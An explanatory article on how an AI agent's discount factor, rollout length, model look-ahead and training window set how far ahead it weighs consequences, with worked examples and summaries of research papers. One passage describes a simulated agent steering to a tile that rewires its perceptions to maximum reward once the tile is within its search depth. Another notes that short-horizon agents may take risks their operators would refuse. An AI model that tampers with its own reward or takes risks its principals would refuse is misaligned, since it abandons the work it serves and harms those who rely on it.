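# How the discount factor, rollout length and training window set an AI agent's evaluation horizon

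## What is an agent's evaluation horizon, and what sets it?

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Many agents choose by comparing what each available action would lead to, but in practice they compare outcomes only up to some point in the future. An agent's effective evaluation horizon is the span of future time over which consequences can change its present choice. A consequence beyond the horizon does not affect that choice, even if it is large and an observer could foresee it.

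Suppose a controller decides each hour whether to run a pump at normal speed, which earns 10 units of money, or to overdrive it, which earns 13. Each overdriven hour also wears the bearings and adds a maintenance bill of 20 units fifty hours later. A controller that adds up the next ten hours of earnings gets 103 units if it overdrives only in the first hour and 100 if it never does, so it overdrives. A controller that adds up the next sixty hours, including the bill, gets 583 units against 600, so it keeps to normal speed. Both controllers have the same pump and the same information, and both add correctly, so their choices differ only because they count a different number of hours.

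The ten-hour controller keeps overdriving the pump even after the delayed losses enter its forecast. From the forty-second hour onwards it forecasts them correctly, but they result from hours already past. They will occur whether the pump now runs fast or slow, so they lower both sums by the same amount and the difference stays at 3 units. From the fifty-first hour, the pump loses 7 units an hour. The definition counts only consequences that can change the choice because the controller forecasts every one of these losses, but only once it is too late to avoid them.

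A horizon also doesn't need a sharp edge. Suppose a controller includes the bill fifty hours away but multiplies it by some weight w between 0 and 1. It overdrives whenever 20w is less than 3, or w is below 0.15. If the bill were 200 units, a weight just over 0.015 would stop it from overdriving. So when weights shrink gradually, a small loss can lie outside the effective horizon while a large loss in the same hour lies inside it.

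### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Researchers usually describe a problem like the pump's as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of decisions made in steps. At each step, the agent observes its current situation, called the *state*, and chooses an *action*, here normal speed or overdrive. It then receives a *reward*, a single number, here the hour's earnings minus any bill due that hour, and the process moves to a new state.

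A state is Markov if it holds everything about the past that matters for the future. The pump's current speed alone would not meet this condition, because two pumps running at the same speed may face very different later losses. A record of which of the last fifty hours the controller overdrove the pump would be enough. The next state may also depend partly on chance. If an overdriven hour damaged the bearings only half the time, the controller would have to use the average loss, 10 units, which is still more than the gain of 3.

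A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state (or a probability to each action). "Always run at normal speed" is a policy, and so is "overdrive unless a bill is due this hour". The *return* is what the agent tries to make large: the total of the rewards from the present step onwards. In the simplest case it is a plain sum,

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

where R₁ is the next reward and T is the last step that counts. Where the process has no last step, that sum may grow without limit, and the usual remedy is a *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. An agent is *myopic* if it gives no weight to anything beyond the current step, or beyond some stated short span. Textbooks have settled on symbols for most of these terms: Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward, π for a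 policy and γ for the discount factor.

Some tasks break naturally into *episodes*, separate runs that each start over, such as games of chess. If the operator rented the pump for 100 hours and handed it back, each rental would be an episode. Other tasks continue without such breaks.

The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from following that policy from each state. For example, suppose the policy is to run the pump at normal speed and the return is counted over the next 100 hours. A state with no overdriven hours on record has a value of 1,000 units. If the controller has overdriven the pump for all of the last fifty hours, the value is zero, because fifty bills of 20 units cancel everything the pump will earn. The values differ even though the pump may be running at the same speed in both states. An agent with the right value function would need to look only one hour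 ahead, because an hour of overdriving earns 3 units more but leads to a state whose value is 20 units lower, with the distant bill already included.

Agents seldom start with the right value function, but they can work out an action's consequences by simulating them. A *model* is anything that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. Engineers may write it by hand, as with the rules of a game, or an agent may learn it from data. A *rollout* is a simulated run through the model. The agent starts from the present state, tries an action, takes the predicted next state, chooses another action there, and continues for a number of steps. The sums of 103 and 583 units above came from a ten-step and a sixty-step rollout, each with one overdriven hour at the start and normal speed after it.

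### The span of the task and the span of the plan

The span over which the pump's owner judges the controller is separate from the length of the controller's sum, and the owner's span changes which policy is best. The table gives the total earnings of three policies over three spans, starting from a pump with no overdriven hours on record.

| Span over which the owner judges | Always normal speed | Always overdrive | Normal speed, then overdrive for the last 50 hours |
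|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 500 | 650 | 650 |
| 100 hours | 1,000 | 300 | 1,150 |
| 1,000 hours | 10,000 | −6,000 | 10,150 |

An owner who checks the accounts after fifty hours will conclude that constant overdriving is the best policy, and by that measure it is. Over any fixed span, the best policy overdrives for the last fifty hours, because the bills for those hours arrive after the evaluation ends. Even a controller with perfect foresight would do this if the owner's accounts closed at the end of the span.

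*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) formally distinguishes two horizons in any planning problem. The evaluation horizon is part of the problem's definition of good performance, so a planner cannot change it. The planning horizon is a parameter given to the planning algorithm. It affects which policy the algorithm produces, and it does not have to match the evaluation horizon.

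Jiang and colleagues use "evaluation horizon" for the span over which an agent is judged, which is more clearly called the *task horizon*. An agent's *effective* evaluation horizon is the span over which consequences can still alter its choice. Like the planning horizon, it belongs to the agent rather than the judge. It is a broader concept than the planning horizon, because an agent's effective horizon may be short for reasons unrelated to how its planner is set.

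Jiang and colleagues express both horizons as discount factors. They define an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and evaluation discount factor, so changing the evaluation discount factor changes the problem. The planner uses a separate guidance discount factor, which they assume is no larger than the evaluation discount factor. In planners that search a tree of simulated futures, practitioners commonly convert the guidance discount factor into a fixed number of steps, so the planning horizon may be either a gradual decline in the weight given to later rewards or a cut-off.

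The loss from a mismatched horizon is measured over the task horizon alone. Jiang and colleagues define the *planning loss* as the gap in the real environment between the score of the best policy for the problem as posed and the score of the policy the planner computed with its own discount factor. They score both policies with the evaluation discount factor and use the starting state where the gap is largest. Suppose a pump has no overdriven hours on record and its owner judges over 1,000 hours. The ten-hour controller earns −6,000 units, even though every choice it made was correct by its own ten-hour sums. The best policy earns 10,150, a gap of 16,150.

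A designer may still have reason to plan over a shorter horizon than the task's. Longer horizons generally take more computation, so even with an accurate model, the designer has to trade decision quality against computing time. Jiang and colleagues found that when the model is estimated from limited data, a shorter horizon can produce a better policy even if computation isn't a constraint. A gap between the two horizons therefore isn't necessarily a mistake. Whether it does harm depends on what happens between the end of the planning horizon and the end of the task, which is when the pump's bills come due.

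The task horizon is fixed for the planner, but people choose it when they pose the problem, and they can choose badly. If the owner cares about the pump's condition over ten years but rewards the controller on quarterly accounts, even a planning horizon that matches the task horizon will leave out most of what the owner cares about.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the similar term "time horizon" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) for the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs to do it. This measure has become common in discussions of AI progress, but it doesn't describe how far ahead the model weighs consequences.

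### Four settings that fix how far ahead an agent looks

Four settings determine the effective evaluation horizon, and they enter at different places in an agent's design.

The discount factor sets how much a delayed reward counts in the total that the agent tries to maximise. If it gives a bill fifty hours away a weight below 0.15, the controller overdrives the pump even with a perfect forecast of the bill.

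The rollout length is the number of future steps that the agent simulates in one planning pass. If the agent overdrives the pump for an hour at the first step, the consequence comes at step 51, so a 50-step rollout ends one step too early to include it.

Model look-ahead affects an agent's predictions. It is the number of steps over which a learned model predicts well enough to improve decisions. If the controller learned its model from earnings records that left out bearing wear, it could simulate 500 hours without ever predicting a repair bill.

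The training window is the stretch of experience after an action whose outcomes can change how training updates that action. If a training procedure credits each action only with the earnings of the following 24 hours, and overdriving earns 3 units more in that window, training strengthens overdriving. The bills appear in the data 50 hours later, where they lower the score of whatever the controller is doing then, even if it is running at normal speed.

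Any one of the four can keep the controller from accounting for the bill, and lengthening another often won't fix this. For example, sixty-step rollouts don't help if the model leaves out bills. Even with an accurate model, the bill will barely affect the controller's choices if the discount factor has reduced its weight to almost zero.

An agent's effective horizon can extend beyond the shortest of the four numbers. A planner can stop its rollout early and add a *terminal value*, an estimate of all the reward that comes after the last simulated step. Training can do something similar through *bootstrapping*, which estimates the value of one state from the estimated values of later states, so that information from beyond the observed steps can reach earlier states. Both methods work because a state's value includes the reward expected after it. In the earlier example, looking one hour ahead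 was enough to reject overdriving because the next state's value already reflected the later consequences. The effective horizon then depends on how good these estimates are, so it can't be determined from the rollout length or training window alone.

Engineers often choose these settings for reasons unrelated to how far ahead the agent should look. A discount factor below 1 keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite. Short rollouts let a controller choose an action in time. A short training window lets the agent learn without waiting long for outcomes, and reduces the data stored in the meantime. Someone who shortens any of these for convenience may unintentionally make the agent ignore later effects, such as those on the pump's bearings.

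An agent that learns a policy directly from experience, without simulating anything, has no rollout length or model look-ahead. Its horizon depends on the discount factor, the training window and any information its value estimates carry back from later steps.

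## How far ahead does a discount factor make an agent look?

With a discount factor γ, a reward k steps away has a weight of γ^k, and the agent tries to maximise

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Researchers call this pattern geometric, or sometimes exponential, discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight and a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7%. The weight never reaches zero, so the formula has no cutoff. People use a discount factor's "horizon" to mean some summary of this falling curve, and three summaries are common.

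All three come from the same sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The weights from delay H onwards add up to γ^H/(1−γ), so their share of the total is γ^H.

The most common summary is the total weight, 1/(1−γ), which is the number of full-weight steps that would count as much as the whole discounted future. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this the quasi-horizon. He reserves "effective horizon" for the half-life, the delay after which half the total weight remains. Setting γ^H to ½ gives H = ln 2/(−ln γ).

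Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, let the user choose what share of the total discount weight the horizon covers. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, states their measure by the weight left over, so the ε-effective horizon is the first delay after which at most a share ε of the total weight remains. For geometric discounting, it is ln ε/ln γ, rounded up to a whole step.

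| Measure, in steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Half-life | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |
| ε-effective horizon, ε = 5% | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| ε-effective horizon, ε = 1% | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |
| Share of weight beyond 1/(1−γ) | 34.9% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

The values in the last row approach 1/e, about 37%, as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, more than a third of the total discount weight lies beyond the "100-step horizon". The same agent has a horizon of 69 or 459 steps under other measures. All of these measures count steps, so an agent that decides more often looks ahead over less clock time with the same γ.

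*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses rewards between 0 and 1 and scales the return to the same range. An agent that ignores everything beyond the ε-effective horizon then misjudges the return by at most ε. Even a small error can still reverse a choice between two nearly equal options.

### A large loss counts from further away

Suppose an action earns 1 now and causes a loss of 10 after D steps. The agent refuses it when 10γ^D > 1, or equivalently when γ > 0.1^(1/D). For D = 100, the threshold is about 0.977. Just above this threshold, 1/(1−γ) is about 44 steps, but the agent still refuses the action because of a loss 100 steps away.

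The threshold for γ depends on the size of the loss. For a loss of 1,000 it falls to about 0.933, where 1/(1−γ) is 15 steps. For a loss of 1.5 it rises to about 0.996, where 1/(1−γ) is 247 steps. Even the 1% measure doesn't give a cut-off. With γ = 0.94, 99% of the weight falls within 75 steps, but a loss of 1,000 at step 100 still counts for about 2, which outweighs the gain of 1.

If an action gains an agent 1 now and loses it L later, the loss deters the agent only if it comes within ln L/(−ln γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, that is 229 steps for a loss of 10, 458 for a loss of 100 and 687 for a loss of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds 229 steps, so the effective evaluation horizon grows only slowly with the stakes. The pump controller gains 3 units by overdriving and loses 20 units fifty hours later, so it refrains only if γ is above about 0.963. At that threshold, 1/(1−γ) is 27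 hours, just over half the delay before the loss.

### Raising γ can change a choice twice

In the pump example, raising γ can change the controller's choice only once, from overdriving to normal speed. In other problems, the choice can change more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork with two branches. One gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ².

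The delayed branch is worth more than 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. At γ = 0.2 it is worth 8, because the agent discounts the 50 heavily, so the agent rejects it. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, and the agent takes it. At γ = 0.8 it is worth 8 again, because the agent now counts most of the loss as well, and the agent rejects it.

Descartes' rule of signs limits how many times an agent's choice between two options can reverse as γ rises. If one option's rewards are subtracted from the other's at each step, the choice can't reverse at more values of γ than the number of times the differences change sign. For the pump, the differences are +3 and later −20, so there is one sign change and one threshold. For the fork, they are −10, +50 and −50, with two sign changes and two thresholds. A designer who raises γ to make an agent take account of a distant harm may therefore first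 make it pursue a nearer gain that leads to the harm. Testing only at a low and a high γ wouldn't reveal what the agent does in between.

### Finding the best γ by experiment

Samiei and colleagues also tested how the best discount factor depends on where rewards lie. Their agent moved around a simple grid world and collected 40 items worth 1 each, which lay in two clusters of 20 at opposite ends. The researchers varied the clusters' spread from a standard deviation of 1 cell to 10. For each spread, they trained agents with ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, chosen so that 1/(1−γ) roughly doubled each time from 2 to 512, with infinity as the final value. The agents kept a table of estimated values and learned by Expected SARSA(λ), a standard method that corrects the estimates after each step and passes part of the correction back to earlier steps.

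In results averaged over ten runs, the best γ after 9,900 episodes was 0.938 (a 16-step horizon) for the five tightest spreads and 0.969 (32 steps) for the five widest. Fewer items per cluster also favoured larger discount factors, especially when the items were widely spread. Each γ in the sweep doubles the horizon of the one before, so the best horizon is known only to within about a factor of two.

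Setting γ = 1 didn't produce the best result, even though the researchers scored the agents by the plain sum of items collected, which is what an undiscounted agent tries to maximise. The best γ for a learner depends on what it can learn as well as on the task, and a lower γ can protect it from overfitting limited experience. In a related comparison of three tasks, the agent's table recorded only its position and direction, not which items were already gone, so its estimates of distant rewards may have been less reliable than those of nearby ones.

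The best horizon varied more between tasks than between spreads. For collecting items, it was again 16 to 32 steps. When the agent had to reach one distant goal while avoiding lava, anything from 32 to 512 steps worked. In a four-room maze with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

Samiei and colleagues therefore built an agent that uses several discount factors at once. It learns a separate table of values for each one, and a small network weights the tables according to the agent's current state. The agent acts on the weighted average, and the network adjusts the weights to make that average predict the undiscounted return. This lets the agent rely on short-horizon estimates in some states and long-horizon estimates in others.

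The researchers ran this agent on the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, using ten random seeds. Its return stayed between 36 and 40, comparable to the return from the best single discount factor for each task. In the maze, every seed learned to reach the prize, worth 36 points, including cases where an ordinary agent with the same γ failed. The agents collected the remaining 4 points less reliably, and only four seeds gave most weight to one of the best discount factors for the maze. The researchers still chose a learning rate for each task by hand, although the method is meant to remove manual tuning. They also restarted exploration at every switch, so the agent didn't have to notice that the task had changed. They haven't yet compared the method with others that adjust γ during learning.

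### Reading γ as a chance of continuing

A discount factor can also describe uncertainty about how long a process will last. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this as a philosophical justification for geometric discounting, where the agent has a 1−γ chance of stopping at each step and assigns no value to what happens afterwards. The chance that it hasn't stopped k steps from now is γ^k. If it adds up its rewards without discounting until it stops, its expected total equals the discounted sum.

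The horizon can be treated as a random stopping time. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of stopping at step t as (1−γ)γ^t, counting from t = 0. The measures in the table then describe the distribution of the process's lifetime. The mean lifetime is 1/(1−γ) steps, the median is the half-life, and at most a fraction ε of lifetimes exceed the ε-effective horizon. A few very long lifetimes pull the mean above the median, and about 37% of lifetimes are longer than the mean.

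Suppose the pump's controller has a 4% chance each hour of shutting down permanently, after which no bills fall due. The chance that the bill arrives is 0.96^50, or 13%, so the expected cost of overdriving is 2.6 units. The controller overdrives the pump because the gain of 3 units is larger. If the hourly chance of shutdown is 3%, the expected cost is 4.4 units and the controller runs the pump at normal speed.

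A discounting agent behaves this way even if its operators intend to run it for years. If there is a real risk that the run will end early, a designer can include that risk in the model of the environment and leave the rewards undiscounted, an option that Lattimore and Hutter also discuss. Discounting the rewards as well would count the same risk twice.

The chance of continuing can also depend on what the agent does. Milosevic and colleagues give each state and action a continuation probability α, which falls when the agent breaches an operating limit, such as the force on a robot's joints. They multiply both the current reward and γ by α. If α is 0.9 at every step, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.891, and the horizon 1/(1−γ) falls from 100 steps to about 9. A breach therefore reduces the agent's current and future reward, which gives it a reason to stay within the limits. The method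 assumes that rewards are never negative, since an agent that expected losses would gain from an early end. On a simulated human body with 90 muscles, one of their algorithms matched the most realistic gait of an existing specialised method, and reached its best result after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the existing method. The method doesn't guarantee that any single action stays within the limits.

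### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of plan

An agent may not know its risk of stopping. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by Peter Sozou for this case. If the risk per unit of time is constant but unknown, and the agent's uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with mean κ, the average chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + κt). Surviving for a long time is evidence that the risk was low all along, so each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by a smaller fraction than the one before.

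Using weights of this form is called hyperbolic discounting. With κ = 0.2 per day, a reward loses half its weight in the first five days, but the next halving takes ten days and the one after that twenty. The weights add up to infinity, so there is no finite total to take a share of, and the measures in the table don't apply. One remedy is to raise the denominator to a power slightly above 1.

Behavioural researchers often use hyperbolic discounting to describe people because it reproduces a common reversal of preference. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. The table compares the two sums when κ = 0.2.

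| Days until the $100 | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | either |
| 1 | 83.3 | 78.6 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | $100 |

The only change is how soon the two offers arrive. A geometric discounter never reverses its preference in this way, because it compares 100 with 110γ at every distance. It prefers the larger sum whenever γ is above 0.909.

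Lattimore and Hutter call a way of discounting time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best by today's weights is still best by the weights the agent will use later. They prove that this holds exactly when the agent's later weights for the remaining steps are a constant multiple of its original ones. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best. But if the ratio between two future weights changes, then for some pair of rewards on those dates, the agent will prefer one at first and the other later.

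If a weight depends only on the delay, the ratio of the weights on days 30 and 31, seen from today, must equal the ratio for today and tomorrow, because the agent will apply that second ratio to the same two days when day 30 arrives. Each step of delay must then reduce the weight by the same factor, so the discounting must be geometric. The economist Robert Strotz found this result in 1955.

A sharp cut-off that moves along with the agent can make its plans seriously inconsistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts the next two steps fully and nothing after them. At each step it can collect a prize or wait, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never collects anything. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 values the first four prizes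 at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it plans to wait two steps and take 3/4, and it follows that plan. Programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead in games have the same moving cut-off, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare there, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

A cut-off at a fixed date avoids this problem because the date stays the same as the agent gets closer to it. However, it leads to the last-minute overdriving described in the earlier pump example.

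*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. An agent that knows how its discount weights will change can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game and planning around their choices. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable plan of this kind always exists under their assumptions, but it may not be unique. The growing-prize example has two such plans, one that collects 1/2 at once and one that waits for 2/3. They also show that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in γ, can cause only limited harm.

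### Discount functions that look further with age

A discount function can be time-consistent without being geometric if it attaches weights to dates rather than delays. The ratio between the weights of two dates then stays the same as the agent approaches them. Hutter considers a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) for step k of the agent's life. The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards add up to half that. So an agent of age 10 has half its remaining weight in the next 10 steps, and an agent of age 1,000 has half in the next 1,000.

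The agent becomes more patient because these weights fall steeply at first and then more gradually. At age 10, the next step has 83% of the current step's weight. At age 100 it has 98%, and at age 1,000 it has 99.8%, as if γ were rising over the agent's life. Power discounting, which uses weights of the form k^(−β) with β above 1, has the same effect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the ε-effective horizon of power discounting at age t as roughly (ε^(1/(1−β)) − 1)t, which is proportional to age.

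With a growing horizon, the designer doesn't have to commit to one time scale. Hutter points out that for every fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, and suggests that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. But a growing horizon makes learning harder. Lattimore and Hutter consider agents that must learn to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. With geometric discounting, some policy comes arbitrarily close to optimal on average in the long run, although no computer could run it. No policy can do this with weights of 1/(k(k+1)), which produce a growing horizon.

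The difference comes from how much time each agent must spend exploring. Some environments give a high reward only after a long sequence of actions that look poor. An agent whose horizon matches its age may have to try sequences as long as its whole history, and if it keeps doing so, the share of its time it wastes never shrinks. An agent with geometric discounting can ignore rewards that take that long to reach.

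### Testing discount functions in simulation

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) compared these discount functions in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, using AIXIjs, a browser-based simulation platform. Their agent knew the environment exactly and planned by sampling possible futures a few steps ahead. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or choose a different action that gave nothing until the sixth time in a row, when it gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned a total of 792, compared with 33,000 for always working towards the large one.

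With geometric discounting, the agent took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or lower and worked towards the large one when γ was 0.6 or higher. At 0.5 it wavered between the two. The researchers' test never detected the agent departing from its previous plan.

Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.8, the agent procrastinated for the whole run. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one, and it ended with a total reward of 792. Under power discounting, the agent kept to its plans. It took small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated between small and large rewards, and finally worked only towards the large reward, earning 15,412 in total.

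These runs illustrate each kind of behaviour, but the thresholds are unreliable. Lamont and colleagues report far-sighted behaviour for κ above 1.8 and short-sighted behaviour below it, although in their own formula a larger κ discounts more steeply. By that formula, κ = 1.8 shouldn't cause procrastination either. The reward of 1,000 is worth 100 from five steps away and 85 from six, so waiting one step loses 15 and gains 4. At κ = 10, the two values are 19.6 and 16.4, so waiting loses only 3.2, less than the 4 it gains, and an exact planner looking ten steps ahead would put off the work forever. Exact planning would also favour the large reward at γ = 0.5, and would do so from the first step under the power discounting they used. The sampling or the software must therefore have contributed to the results.

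### Planning for people who discount hyperbolically

The shape of the discount curve also matters when an agent has to predict someone else's choices. Moore and colleagues study an AI system that decides when to nudge a person towards a goal, such as an app that encourages daily physiotherapy exercises. The person discounts hyperbolically and may settle for a nearer, smaller reward. A nudge makes them more far-sighted for one step, so the system has to predict when they would give up without one. Planning with hyperbolic discounting takes more computation because the system can't use the usual method of calculating a state's value from the next state's value.

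Their solution is to model the person with a single geometric discount factor, γ = 1/(1 + κ), which is the weight the hyperbolic curve gives to a delay of one step. The curve has its steepest proportional drop over that first step, so applying the same drop to every step makes the modelled person at least as impatient as the real one. The system may then nudge someone who didn't need it, but it won't wrongly assume that someone will persevere.

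With κ = 1, a person values a goal worth 1 after four steps at 0.2 and a distraction worth 0.3 after one step at 0.15, so they head for the goal without a nudge. The system uses γ = 0.5 and values the goal at 0.06 and the distraction at 0.15, so it sends an unnecessary nudge. Moore and colleagues prove that the system never misses a necessary nudge if actions have predictable results, no rewards or penalties arise along the way, the person acts predictably and the system assumes that nudges are fully effective. An older approximation, γ = e^(−κ), also never misses one under these conditions, but it always gives a lower γ (0.37 here) and so causes more unnecessary nudges.

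The researchers then relaxed these assumptions in 1,000 randomly generated problems with simulated people. When the system had to learn how actions changed the situation, the geometric model earned more reward than the hyperbolic one, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted their valuations more accurately overall but missed more of the nudges that mattered. Its disadvantage came from errors in what the system had learned about the environment. When the researchers supplied the true dynamics, the hyperbolic model did as well as a system with full knowledge.

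A fixed γ had less of an advantage as goals became more distant, where a γ learned from the person's behaviour fitted better. The simulated people also never reconsidered their plans as a reward came closer, so the experiments don't test whether a geometric model works for preference reversals.

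## How does the length of a planning rollout limit what an agent considers?

A discount factor makes later rewards count for less, but an agent that relies only on a planning rollout gives no weight to anything after the rollout's last step. Assuming a perfect model, in which every simulated step matches what would really happen, separates this effect from prediction errors.

An agent with rollouts of length H compares sequences of H actions by the sum

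R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(H−1)R_H.

The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state and plans again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control. Each rollout covers the next H steps, so it ends one step later than the previous one.

The sum over an H-step rollout excludes the reward at step H+1, so that reward has zero weight whatever the value of γ. With γ = 0.99, the pump controller's bill would count for 12.1 units, enough to stop the controller from overdriving the pump, but a 50-step rollout leaves the bill out. Extending the rollout by one step would include it.

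Designers accept short rollouts because long ones take a lot of computation. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five actions and 10 billion sequences of ten. Planners usually explore only the most promising sequences, which makes deeper searches practical, but the number of possible sequences still grows tenfold with each added step.

### Behaviour near a sharp cut-off

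An agent's behaviour can change abruptly when something comes within its rollout. Aslanides describes an agent that planned six steps ahead as it searched a maze for a tile that dispensed rewards. The maze also held a tile that would alter the agent so that everything it perceived carried the maximum reward. Once that tile was within six steps, the agent stopped searching and went straight to it. After the change, the agent had no incentive to do anything useful. An observer could not have predicted this from its earlier behaviour.

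The cut-off also affects the last steps of each plan. In Lamont and colleagues' experiments, the procrastinating agent used the last three steps of each ten-step plan to collect small rewards, because three steps were too few to earn the large reward again.

A short rollout can also make an agent take more risks. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step and can take a gamble that gains it 7 units but has a 5% chance of ending its run. If it counts 100 future steps, its expected loss from the risk is about 5 units, so it gambles, but if it counts 200, the expected loss is about 10 units and it refuses.

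*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses this effect for agents that have to survive on a limited budget. In its example, the agent stops choosing the risky action once its horizon reaches a length between 100 and 200 steps. If the people an agent works for care about a longer span than it is programmed or able to optimise, it may take risks that they would have refused.

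### Adding a terminal value

A terminal value adds an estimate of what comes after the rollout:

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(H−1)R_H + γ^H V(s_H).

Here s_H is the state at the end of the rollout, and V(s_H) is the estimated discounted reward the agent can still obtain from there.

With a terminal value, the agent's horizon depends on how much of the future that value covers. Suppose a pump controller uses rollouts of ten one-hour steps, and its terminal value counts only earnings from the 24 hours after the rollout ends. The controller looks 34 hours ahead and misses a bill due in 50 hours. If the terminal value covers the whole future, the discount factor again determines how much a distant event counts.

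*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a robot steering around an obstacle. The routes to the left and right look equally good within the rollout, but beyond its last step the right route crosses a puddle, which would lower the robot's reward. The terminal value is lower on that side, so the robot goes left.

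The rollout length still matters, because it determines how much an error in V can affect the choice. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) describes H-step planning as one-step planning with improved estimates. A standard update improves the estimates by replacing each state's value with the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. An H-step planner chooses as a one-step planner would after H−1 rounds of this update. Each round reduces the largest error in the estimates to at most γ times its previous size, and the final one-step comparison discounts the remaining error once more. An error in V therefore enters the decision multiplied by at most γ^H.

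### How much a wrong terminal value can cost

Banerjee and colleagues use the same factor to limit the loss from a single decision. Let B be the largest error in the terminal value at any state the agent can reach in H steps. The agent's score for a plan is then wrong by at most Bγ^H. In the worst case, it overrates a poor plan by that amount and underrates the best plan by the same amount. If it takes the first action of the plan it prefers and acts perfectly afterwards, its loss is at most

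2Bγ^H,

plus any shortfall from failing to find the plan with the highest score.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9, H = 10 and B = 10. Two plans earn the same reward over ten steps. The first ends in a state worth 100, which the agent rates at 110, and the second ends in a state worth 119, which it rates at 109. The agent chooses the first plan. The end states differ in value by 19, and γ^10 is 0.349, so the agent loses 6.6 units of value, which is within the bound of 7.0.

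An agent that replans forever could lose this much at every step, so its total discounted loss over the whole run is at most 2Bγ^H/(1−γ) if B holds in every state it visits and its search is exact. The table shows both limits for B = 10.

| Rollout length H | One decision, γ = 0.9 | Whole run, γ = 0.9 | One decision, γ = 0.99 | Whole run, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 180 | 19.8 | 1,980 |
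| 10 | 7.0 | 70 | 18.1 | 1,809 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 1,210 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 7.3 | 732 |

A ten-step rollout removes about two-thirds of the possible loss from one decision at γ = 0.9, but less than a tenth at γ = 0.99. The more weight an agent gives to the distant future, the more it depends on its terminal value, because a rollout of practical length covers only a small part of the rewards it considers.

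Leaving out the terminal value is the same as setting it to zero, which makes B as large as the whole value of the future. For a pump that earns 10 units an hour, with γ = 0.99, B is 1,000 units.

These limits are often pessimistic, because only differences between errors can change a choice. If the agent overrates every state by 10, it still ranks its plans correctly.

In another respect the table may be too favourable, because it keeps B fixed as H grows. A longer rollout can reach states less familiar to the agent, where its estimates are worse. Banerjee and colleagues also consider errors that can grow in proportion to the distance travelled, in which case their limit falls roughly as Hγ^H. With γ = 0.9, a ten-step rollout then leaves about 74% of the original limit, compared with 35% if the error stays the same.

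### The horizon effect in game search

Chess programs traditionally search a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Hutter calls this a "naive truncation" that keeps the search tree reasonably small. A win counts the same whenever it comes, so γ is 1 and the factor γ^H doesn't shrink as the search gets deeper. Searching deeper helps only if it reaches the end of the game or positions the program can judge more accurately.

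Suppose a chess program looks three half-moves ahead: its own move, the opponent's reply and its own next move. It judges the final position by adding up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop worth 3. The opponent is about to capture the program's bishop, and nothing can save it. If the program makes an ordinary move, the opponent takes the bishop on the second half-move, for a loss of 3.

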